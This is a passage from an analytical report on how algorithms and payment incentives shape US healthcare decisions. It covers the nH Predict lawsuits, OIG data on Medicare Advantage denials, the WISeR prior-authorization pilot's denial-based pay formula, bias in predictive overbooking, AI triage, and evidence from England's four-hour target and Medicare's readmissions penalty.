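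The September hearing was about money. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they paid for review by professionals and got nH Predict instead. The court allowed UnitedHealth to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices a regulator has approved. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to rely on their alternative theory, which seeks compensation for the broken promises themselves.

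Humana also used naviHealth. Five Humana members sued in Kentucky over the same program. In *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that Humana used the program in place of real doctors to deny care.

### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs in the Minnesota case allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, the most quoted number in the case, and that UnitedHealth knows it. UnitedHealth denies this. The plaintiffs base the figure on appeals. They allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either in the insurer's internal process or before federal administrative law judges. The legal phrase means that they believe the claim but have not yet proved it.

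The 90% figure is at most the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. An error rate for the predictions would compare predicted stays with how long patients needed care, including patients whose coverage continued without dispute. It would also need to separate the program's errors from the reviewers'. If nH Predict predicted 25 days and a physician wrongly ended coverage on day 15, the reversal would count toward the 90% even though the prediction may have been right.

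The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That number comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. In the best recent data on skilled nursing admissions in Medicare Advantage, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials.

### The inspector general's two studies

Those data come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which published two studies in June 2026. The studies examined requests for admission to post-acute care that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations handled in June 2024.

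HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions for weeks at a time, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes. The table combines the results of both reports with the denial and appeal rates that KFF reports from the same studies.

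| Type of care | Share of requests denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers refused the most expensive care most often. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital and $24,000 for an inpatient rehabilitation stay. The three largest insurers denied both kinds of care more often than most other insurers did. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade association, identifies the three as UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health.

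Organizations' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%. The organizations and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The inspector general treated the gap as unexplained and wanted Medicare to investigate it, though an insurer might argue that these patients can get the care where they live.

naviHealth processed half of all the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them. Organizations that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Out of every 100 requests, then, naviHealth handled 50 and denied seven, while everyone else together handled 50 and denied about five. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97%. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker’s' *Feds shed light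 on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

### The denials nobody appealed

Of every 100 skilled nursing denials, patients appealed about 18, and the insurers reversed 17 of those, or about 95%. That rate may not apply to the other 82, because patients choose whether to appeal and the study has no second decision for those who didn't.

Write a for the share of denials that patients appeal, v for the overturn rate, and u for the unknown share of unappealed denials that insurers would also have reversed. Then:

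share of all denials that would be reversed = a × v + (1 − a) × u

For skilled nursing, 18% of denials were appealed, and 95% of those were reversed. If none of the unappealed denials would have been reversed on appeal, the share of all denials that were or would have been reversed is 17%. If all of them would have been, it is 99%. The data are consistent with any figure in between. The same calculation gives 13% to 77% for long-term care hospitals and 13% to 82% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

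The reversal rate for unappealed denials, u, is probably below 95%, because hospitals have limited staff for appeals and tend to pick the cases they expect to win. But many people don't appeal because they are ill, alone or unaware that they can, which has little to do with whether the denial was right. Some of them, such as confused patients with no family nearby, may need the facility most. If one in ten unappealed denials would have been reversed, the rate for all denials would be 25%, and if half would have been, it would be 58%. Both rates are too high for patients who are too weak to go home, but they call for very different responses from a regulator, and only a fresh review of unappealed denials could show which is closer to the true rate.

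Insurers approved 88% of skilled nursing requests at the first attempt. Of every 1,000 requests, they denied about 120 and later reversed about 21 of those denials, or roughly 2% of all requests.

Some reversals probably happen because the hospital's first request lacked documents that the appeal supplied, not because the first reviewer misjudged the patient. But that's a weak defense of a 95% overturn rate, because an insurer that lacks a therapist's note could ask for it. The same hospitals also send the requests for rehabilitation facilities, where insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials. To explain that gap, missing paperwork would have to be a much bigger problem for skilled nursing than for more complicated care.

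KFF suggests another explanation. If the insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score Medicare publishes. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore choose to grant them all. Some of the 95% would then be denials the insurer still thought were right. But whether a denial was reversed would then depend on whether the patient appealed, which is hardly better for the 82 patients who didn't.

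Insurers have a stronger argument about overuse. Medicare covers a skilled nursing stay only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in such a facility. UnitedHealth Group points out that a patient who could do the same therapy at home does not qualify, and that Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly to control such spending. A plan that approved every request would pay for some stays that do patients no good. The argument is strongest for long-term care hospitals, where insurers upheld most of their denials on appeal, and weakest for skilled nursing, where they reversed nearly every denial that a patient challenged.

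Denials that insurers later reverse still do harm. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many members owe a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

### Did the algorithm cause the denials?

The inspector general's studies compared insurers and contractors, which differ in their patients, staff, rules and software. Any of these differences could explain naviHealth's higher denial rate, so the studies did not isolate the effect of any algorithm.

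The 97% overturn rate may be unrelated to nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used the program for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, more than a year before the requests in the study. It also says naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did use it to refuse admissions, but most of their stories are about insurers ending a stay that had already begun, whereas the inspector general counted only requests for admission.

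An earlier investigation covers a more relevant period. In October 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denials of skilled nursing care accelerated once naviHealth began managing post-acute care. The plaintiffs cite the subcommittee's figures for all post-acute care, which show the denial rate rising from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The company says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, which implies that they had used it for some of that work before then, so the rise in denials may overlap with the program's use.

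But in those years UnitedHealthcare also handed reviews to a new contractor with its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes. The subcommittee found that a company committee had approved a separate "auto authorization model" after learning that it sped up reviews and increased denials. That approval is more direct evidence about UnitedHealthcare's priorities than the rise in the denial rate, but it doesn't show how many denials nH Predict caused, if any.

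The inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on every prior authorization request, including the type of care and the contractor. The inspector general also recommended that CMS find out what goes wrong in the first review of skilled nursing requests and why denial rates differ so much between insurers, between contractors, and between nursing home residents and other patients. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general still lists the data recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

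CMS has begun a pilot that collects more detailed figures for each plan and service, and it expects to require reporting from 2027. KFF, however, thinks the results are several years away. To show whether a program such as nH Predict affects denials, the data would also need to include which software the reviewer used and what it predicted for each patient.

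## Can paying reviewers from savings be made safe by penalties for error?

Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, CMS pays companies to review treatment requests in traditional Medicare and gives them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse. A public guide explains how CMS pays the companies, whereas patients suing UnitedHealth have spent three years trying to learn what it rewarded its reviewers for. WISeR began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. One technology company in each state, which CMS encourages to use AI, reviews requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Before WISeR, doctors in traditional Medicare rarely needed advance approval.

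A doctor can still treat the patient without asking first. The company then reviews the records before Medicare pays the bill, and earns a similar share if it refuses.

### What a denial pays

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the agency calculates the payment for each denied request. In symbols:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the regional benchmark, the amount Medicare typically pays in that area when a patient gets the service. CMS calculates it by averaging approved claims from the previous 12 months, adjusted to current prices and excluding the patient's share. The benchmark serves as an estimate of the spending that a denial prevented, which nobody can observe because no bill arrives. If a patient who can't get an injection has an operation instead, Medicare saves less than B or loses money, but the company's payment stays the same.

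The discount, d, is the share of claims for that service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps companies from earning money for refusals that Medicare was already making. The 25% payment rate is the same for every service and state. The quality multiplier, q, gives a company its full payment if it scores at least 85% on CMS's quality measures, 95% of the payment if it scores from 60% to 84%, and 90% if it scores lower.

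Under the formula, a company earns money only by denying requests, and it earns the most by denying expensive services. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) puts Medicare's average payment for a visit involving a nerve stimulator at $17,200 in 2024. A company paid a quarter of that would earn $4,300, before the discount, for denying one request.

CMS pays the company only once per patient and service, no matter how many times the provider resubmits the request, and the company bears the cost of every extra review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason to get the first decision right. The company also earns nothing if it approves a resubmission sent within 120 days or if the provider wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid, it takes the money back.

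### What a wrongful denial earns

The figures in this example are invented. A woman needs an injection that meets Medicare's rules. The benchmark is $1,000, the discount is 10% and the company has a top quality score, so a denial pays the company $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225. The first review costs the company $40, a second $60, and supplying records for an appeal $20.

| What happens | Payment the company keeps | Its costs | Its gain or loss |
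|---|---|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 | $40 | −$40 |
| It denies the request and nobody contests it | $225 | $40 | +$185 |
| It denies the request, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| It denies the request and the provider wins an appeal | $0 | $60 | −$60 |
| It denies the request, then approves a new one sent after 120 days | $225 | $100 | +$125 |

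The last result follows from the guide's definitions. A request sent more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so approving it does not cancel the payment for the earlier denial. If a patient gives up in March and tries again in August, Medicare may pay for her injection while the company keeps its payment for the March denial.

Appeals are also difficult because a provider can't appeal a refused request directly. It has to perform the procedure, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal that denial. Few surgeons will want to implant a stimulator when payment depends on an appeal, so resubmitting the request matters much more than appealing.

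Let p be the chance that the provider resubmits in time and the company reverses its wrongful denial. Compared with approving the request at once, the denial gains the company on average:

(1 − p) × $225 − p × $60

This is positive unless p is above 79%. With the worst quality score, the payment falls to $202.50 and the threshold to 77%, so the quality multiplier barely changes the incentive. If the company reverses one wrongful denial in five, each one is worth an average of $168 more than an approval. To remove that gain, CMS would have to withhold the $225 for every reversal and also charge an $840 fine, which WISeR does not include.

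The quality multiplier applies to all of a quarter's payments, so the penalty is larger than it looks from a single case. A company with 1,000 payable denials at $225 each would lose $22,500 by falling from the top band to the bottom. But it would earn that back with 112 more uncontested denials, and once its score is below 60%, further errors don't reduce the multiplier.

The example shows that withholding payment for reversed denials is a weak penalty when most patients don't contest denials. But a fine of $840 would lead companies to start approving doubtful requests to avoid it. None of this shows that any company knowingly denies necessary care.

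### Limits and prices

Some of WISeR's safeguards are hard constraints, at least as written. The company must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review every refusal on medical grounds. The company must also accept unlimited resubmissions and arrange a conversation with a specialist if the doctor asks for one when resubmitting.

However, the company may also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documentation. It can earn as much from such a refusal as from one that stops a useless operation, provided the request includes the few details CMS needs to calculate the payment.

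Breaking the coverage rules has consequences only if someone notices. CMS says it will audit decisions regularly. Inaccurate decisions lower the company's quality score, as do decisions that miss the three-day deadline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes these records. EFF points out that a low score costs a company only 5% to 10% of its payments.

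CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. Removal would cost the company years of income, which could outweigh the gains in the example. But each state has only one company, so CMS would need someone to take over the removed company's reviews, and the companies probably know this.

Since July, doctors can also earn an exemption. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and gets at least 90% of them approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. The company may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. It can't earn anything from requests by exempt doctors, and its own decisions determine who qualifies. It could keep a doctor under review by refusing 11 of her 100 requests. But exempting reliable doctors saves the company the cost of approving their requests, so it may want to exempt them.

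### The case for the pilot

CMS chose services that it considers vulnerable to fraud, waste or misuse. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF, and skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the 2024 total. The average price of a skin substitute treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200 over those five years, and federal inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Under fee-for-service, doctors earn more by performing more of these procedures, and almost nobody used to check in advance whether the patient needed them.

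Unnecessary procedures also carry risks for patients. The physician Levin-Scherz (2026) argues in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that requiring approval for elective procedures without clear evidence that they work can protect patients from side effects as well as save money. He considers all the targeted services low-value, though some patients might benefit. CMS says the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, so a patient who qualified for an injection in 2025 still qualifies.

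The fraud argument is much stronger for skin substitutes than for the rest of the list. Spending on all the other services together rose by only 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services as a whole. CMS has also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide, from an average of $1,470 per square centimeter in 2024 to about $127 for most uses. It expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026, far more than the reviews are likely to save. The reviewers deal mostly with people in pain, since 86% of patients who received any of the targeted services in 2024 had an orthopedic pain treatment, most commonly for the back, neck or joints.

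### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

In October, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published in JAMA the first study of the pilot's effects. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records, to compare the six states with the rest of the country in the two years before the launch and the six months after. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%.

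Levin-Scherz reports the changes before the researchers' statistical adjustments:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but postponed | −2% | +5% |

Much of the effect on injections reflects growth in other states that did not occur in the pilot states. The postponed services serve as a control group, because a general decline in treatment in the six states should have affected them too. They showed no statistically significant change, which supports the view that the reviews caused the fall, but the unadjusted difference is seven percentage points in the same direction. The two services that KFF lists as postponed accounted for less than 1% of spending on the original list, so the control group may be too small to rule out a modest decline from some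 other cause.

The effect also faded between the first and second quarters, from a reduction of about 21% to 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for other services. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggests that doctors are adapting quickly and asks whether the extra work is worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care.

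The study did not measure whether patients needed the procedures they missed. It also can't distinguish procedures that were refused from those that were delayed or that doctors stopped requesting. It can't isolate the effect of the payment formula either, because prior authorization, AI and pay from savings all began in the same states on the same day. Reviewers on a flat fee might have produced the same fall, and CMS could have tested this by paying some of the companies that way.

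### A bad launch or a bad incentive?

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for an injection in his spine. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. Tahir reports that the clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and that he hasn't gone.

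In April, Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for replies, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for injections. The hospitals also reported hiring staff to handle the requests, a cost that does not appear in Medicare's savings. Hospitals lose revenue when reviewers refuse a procedure, and Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, but the reported waits are consistent with CMS's own records.

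Those records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. EFF published them in October among more than 800 further pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, describe. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarizes the letters:

- **New Jersey:** Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
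- **Arizona:** Zyter had not sent any decision letters to providers or patients.
- **Washington:** Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- **Ohio:** Innovaccer's portal was due on January 5 and was still not working by an extended deadline of February 5. CMS demanded a plan to fix the problems and threatened to withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines.

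Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review.

Most of this looks like the result of a bad launch. CMS named the companies on November 6, 2025, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, which left them eight weeks to prepare. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A company that earns money only from denials would be unlikely to choose this. Companies also earn nothing from unanswered requests, so the payment formula gives them no direct reason to let a backlog build up.

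Texas had the same payment formula and a smoother start. In March, Cohere Health, the reviewer there, told the Texas Medical Association that it approved most online requests in real time. West reports in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that the association's president called the updates encouraging.

The denial rates are harder to blame on the launch. Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That leaves 16% refused, about twice the 2024 rate in Medicare Advantage. EFF found that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved.

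A high denial rate could also mean the pilot is working, since CMS chose services it thinks doctors overuse, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers every kind of care. Doctors were new to the paperwork, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as they learn it. The formula alone can't explain why Virtix refused so much more than Cohere, because both companies work under it. If the incentive is a problem, denials should stay high after doctors learn the rules, especially for expensive procedures and for patients whose doctors seldom resubmit. CMS could check this by auditing denials that nobody contested.

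Launch faults can also make the incentive worse. A doctor who gets a blank letter doesn't know what to correct, so she is less likely to resubmit within 120 days and the company is more likely to keep its payment. Even when the formula works as CMS intended, it gives little weight to a patient's time. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, had such severe back pain that he couldn't leave the house. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. Under the formula, Virtix should earn nothing from that refusal, but the only penalty for his wait is any effect on the company's quality score.

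Waiting for decisions could do more harm if the pilot expands. In a June 2025 planning document, which EFF obtained, CMS considers adding services that need urgent decisions, such as air ambulance transport and cancer treatment.

### Who decides, and what Congress has done

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. CMS's parent department argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and changed no coverage rules. GAO replied that the pilot moves decisions from Medicare's regular contractors to the companies, whose findings the contractors must now follow, and that the companies' technology and pay could change the outcome. GAO did not find that the companies were making wrong decisions, and said the effect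 on coverage was still unclear.

GAO also compares how Medicare pays its other reviewers. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a denial and CMS needs no penalty to offset a gain, but they also have less reason to look hard for waste. Recovery auditors do work for a share of the money they recover, but they review bills that Medicare has already paid. Their mistakes cost hospitals money after patients have been treated, whereas a WISeR reviewer's mistake can prevent a patient from getting treatment.

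The American Medical Association warned CMS in 2025 that paying companies based on how much care they deny creates a clear risk of inappropriate denials. Several attempts in Congress to end the pilot have failed. The House Appropriations Committee voted to block its funding in September 2025, but the final spending law did not include that provision. The committee tried again in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but that bill stalled. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

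The temporary spending law that has kept the WISeR pilot running expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the pilot.

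## When do faster scheduling, triage and discharge harm patients?

When an insurer refuses an injection that a patient needs, it saves money but leaves her worse off. Saving time is different, because patients usually want to see a doctor sooner and go home sooner. Much of the software that hospitals use to fill appointments, sort emergency patients and plan discharges is meant to make care faster. Whether this harms patients depends on how staff and software save the time. For example, a clinic can keep its doctors busy by making some patients wait, and a hospital can reduce readmissions by turning returning patients away.

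Few studies have measured how operational software affects patients' health. There is much better evidence on the effects of two efficiency targets that did not involve AI: England's four-hour limit in emergency departments and the US penalty for readmissions.

### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

Missed appointments leave doctors idle, so many clinics book two patients into some slots. With predictive overbooking, a model estimates each patient's chance of not turning up, and the software uses the estimates to decide who shares a slot. It looks for the schedule with the lowest cost:

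cost = a × patients' waiting time + b × doctor's overtime + c × doctor's idle time

The weights a, b and c set how much each kind of lost time matters. The formula adds up everyone's waiting time, so one patient waiting an hour counts the same as 12 patients waiting five minutes each.

In this invented example, a doctor has three 20-minute appointments left and four patients to see, so two patients must share the last appointment. The two patients from group A each have a 10% chance of not turning up, and the two from group B each have a 40% chance. If both patients sharing the appointment come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 20 minutes and the doctor finishes 20 minutes late.

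| Who shares the last appointment | Expected waiting, overtime and idle time (minutes of each) | Average wait for group A patients who come | Average wait for group B patients who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from group B | 7.2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| One from each group | 10.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Two from group A | 16.2 | 9.0 | 0 |

Pairing the two patients from group B minimizes the objective whatever its weights are, so nobody from group A ever waits. This happens even if the software has no data on group membership and its predictions are perfectly accurate.

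In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019), Samorani, Harris and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than the others. Harris said in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) that patients may miss appointments for reasons they can't control, such as poor transport. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggests that long waits may discourage patients and lead to more missed appointments, which would make those patients look like even better candidates for double-booking.

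The researchers fixed this by changing the objective. In the earlier version, they added the racial disparity to the quantities the software minimizes, which eliminated the disparity with no significant increase in scheduling cost. In the later version, the software minimizes the waiting time of the racial group predicted to wait longest, instead of that of all patients. This also eliminated the disparity at a similar cost. Methods that ignored race could not achieve both fairness and efficiency, much as removing race from Impact Pro's inputs did not make its scores fair.

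In the example, pairing one patient from each group narrows the gap but raises the doctor's overtime and idle time by half. A full clinic day offers many more possible schedules, some with nearly the same cost, which may be why the fix added so little cost in the real data. Harris calls it a "win-win-win situation", which is slightly overstated. If the original schedule already had the lowest possible cost, shortening one group's waits must lengthen other patients' waits or waste more of the doctor's time. A disparity term is also only a penalty weight, so a large enough saving could still outweigh it.

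The 30% refers to time in a waiting room, and the study does not show that anyone's health suffered. Overbooking may even help patients if it lets the clinic offer earlier appointments. For a woman with heart failure, 20 minutes in a waiting room probably matters less than whether she is seen this week or next month, but the cost formula leaves out the wait for an appointment.

### Sorting emergency patients faster

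A long wait in an emergency department can be dangerous. Triage nurses commonly sort patients into five levels of urgency. Patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor first, while those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track for simple problems. Patients at level 3 typically wait longer. Under-triage means assigning a sick patient to a low-urgency level, where staff may not realize how ill she is.

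*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a June 2026 paper by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, examined the finances of an AI triage tool at three emergency departments in one health system. It used visits from a 2025 study of the tool by Taylor and colleagues in NEJM AI. The tool predicts a patient's risk of critical care (an intensive care stay or death in the hospital), emergency surgery and admission. It bases these predictions on the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

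The table compares the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The shares for levels 1 and 2 are what remains after subtracting the shares for the other levels.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
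| Visits in the financial analysis | 81,464 | 89,259 |

After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. They also say the faster flow made room for the extra visits.

The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, while the number at levels 4 and 5 grew by more than 12,000. The tool may have correctly moved patients with minor problems out of the ambiguous middle level. The departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still affecting emergency care, so more people with minor problems may also have come in. Or nurses may have under-triaged more patients.

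A shorter median stay doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If one in every 1,000 of the 32,300 low-urgency visits after the change involved a critically ill patient in the wrong queue, that would be about 32 people, far too few to affect the median. Comparing the share of critically ill patients whom nurses placed at levels 4 and 5 before and after the change would be a better measure of safety.

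The tool has an important advantage over Impact Pro because its labels are medical events instead of costs. But one of them, admission, still reflects doctors' past decisions, including any biased ones. A hospital could also make the department look faster without retraining the model by raising the risk thresholds for levels 1 and 2.

Hospitals have a strong financial reason to move patients through faster. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, mostly because of the extra visits. Levin and colleagues estimate that the operating margin rose from 5.8% to 13.4% if 70% of costs are fixed and another 10% did not change. If every visit costs the same, the margin stayed at 5.8%. The first method is closer to how a hospital manager would see costs, because a department has to staff its night shift however many patients come.

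The study did not model costs and benefits from the patient's perspective. It also excluded the 2.2% of visits in which patients left before staff decided whether to admit them. Some of those patients may have given up waiting, which would put them among those a slow department is most likely to harm. Danaher, which owns the company that sells the tool, funded the study, and two of the researchers are entitled to royalties.

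Evidence from elsewhere is limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a larger review, pooled results only for how well the tools identify or predict illness. Accurate predictions don't necessarily help patients, because nurses may ignore them or the department may have no free beds.

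### A time limit that saved lives

In December 2004, England began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Hospitals installed computer systems that alerted staff as patients approached the limit. A medical student complained that staff referred to patients by how long they had been there.

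In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) estimated that a target like this reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among the patients it affected, even though it could easily have led to rushed and careless treatment. They studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

England introduced the target everywhere at once and had no systematic records of earlier waits, so the researchers had no ordinary comparison group. They relied instead on the pattern of waiting times, which showed far more patients leaving just before the four-hour mark than at nearby times. They assumed that the target affected only stays between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the data to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the limit.

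They still had to separate two effects on outcomes such as deaths:

observed outcome = outcome without the target + composition effect + distortion effect

The composition effect arises because the target moves some patients from after the four-hour mark to before it. If patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, the death rate just before the mark will rise even if nobody's care has changed. The distortion effect is how the target changes what happens to the same patients, and only this effect shows whether the target helped or harmed them.

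Affected patients left the department 21 minutes sooner on average. Those whose departure the target moved from after the four-hour mark to before it left 59 minutes sooner on average. The 30-day death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, and the death rate after a year was still about 3% lower. Gruber and colleagues' final version, published in 2023, gives the same figures for waiting times and 30-day deaths. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012-13, while the 2019 draft estimated 17,800.

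The target also distorted doctors' decisions. They ordered more tests, and the chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so doctors probably made many of them to meet the target. The extra admissions raised total costs by about 5%. Even so, each extra year of life cost an estimated $43,000, assuming the benefit lasted only one year.

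The fall in deaths seems to have come more from shorter waits than from the extra admissions, which could also have saved lives. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most severe diagnoses, and their death rates fell most, although their admissions did not rise more than other patients'. When the wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. Deaths fell most among patients with conditions that need rapid treatment, such as sepsis and stroke, and did not change significantly among cancer patients. The researchers acknowledge in VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove that shorter waits caused the improvement.

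The method also depends on doctors not choosing healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers checked this using characteristics that the target could not have changed. The hurried patients had similar ages but slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the estimated benefit too small. Because of the target, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours waited longer when other patients were close to the limit.

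Other evidence suggests that long waits are dangerous. A study of more than five million patients in England, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. The study was observational, so the link may partly reflect sicker patients waiting longer. Australia's four-hour rule reduced crowding, but its effect on deaths within 30 days was unclear, according to Open Forum. The English result may not apply to every time limit or health system.

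### The readmissions penalty and heart-failure deaths

Medicare's penalty for readmissions also aimed to improve care and save money. Congress created it in 2010, and it took effect in October 2012, at first covering returns within 30 days of a stay for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Atul Gupta estimates in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* that one readmission above the threshold could cost a hospital five to six times the average payment for a stay. With an average payment of about $10,000, preventing that readmission was worth more than $50,000.

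Readmissions fell, but heart-failure patients became more likely to die soon after leaving the hospital. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared four periods between 2005 and 2015, covering 8.3 million hospital stays. The share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the program was announced, by 0.49 points after the announcement, and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began.

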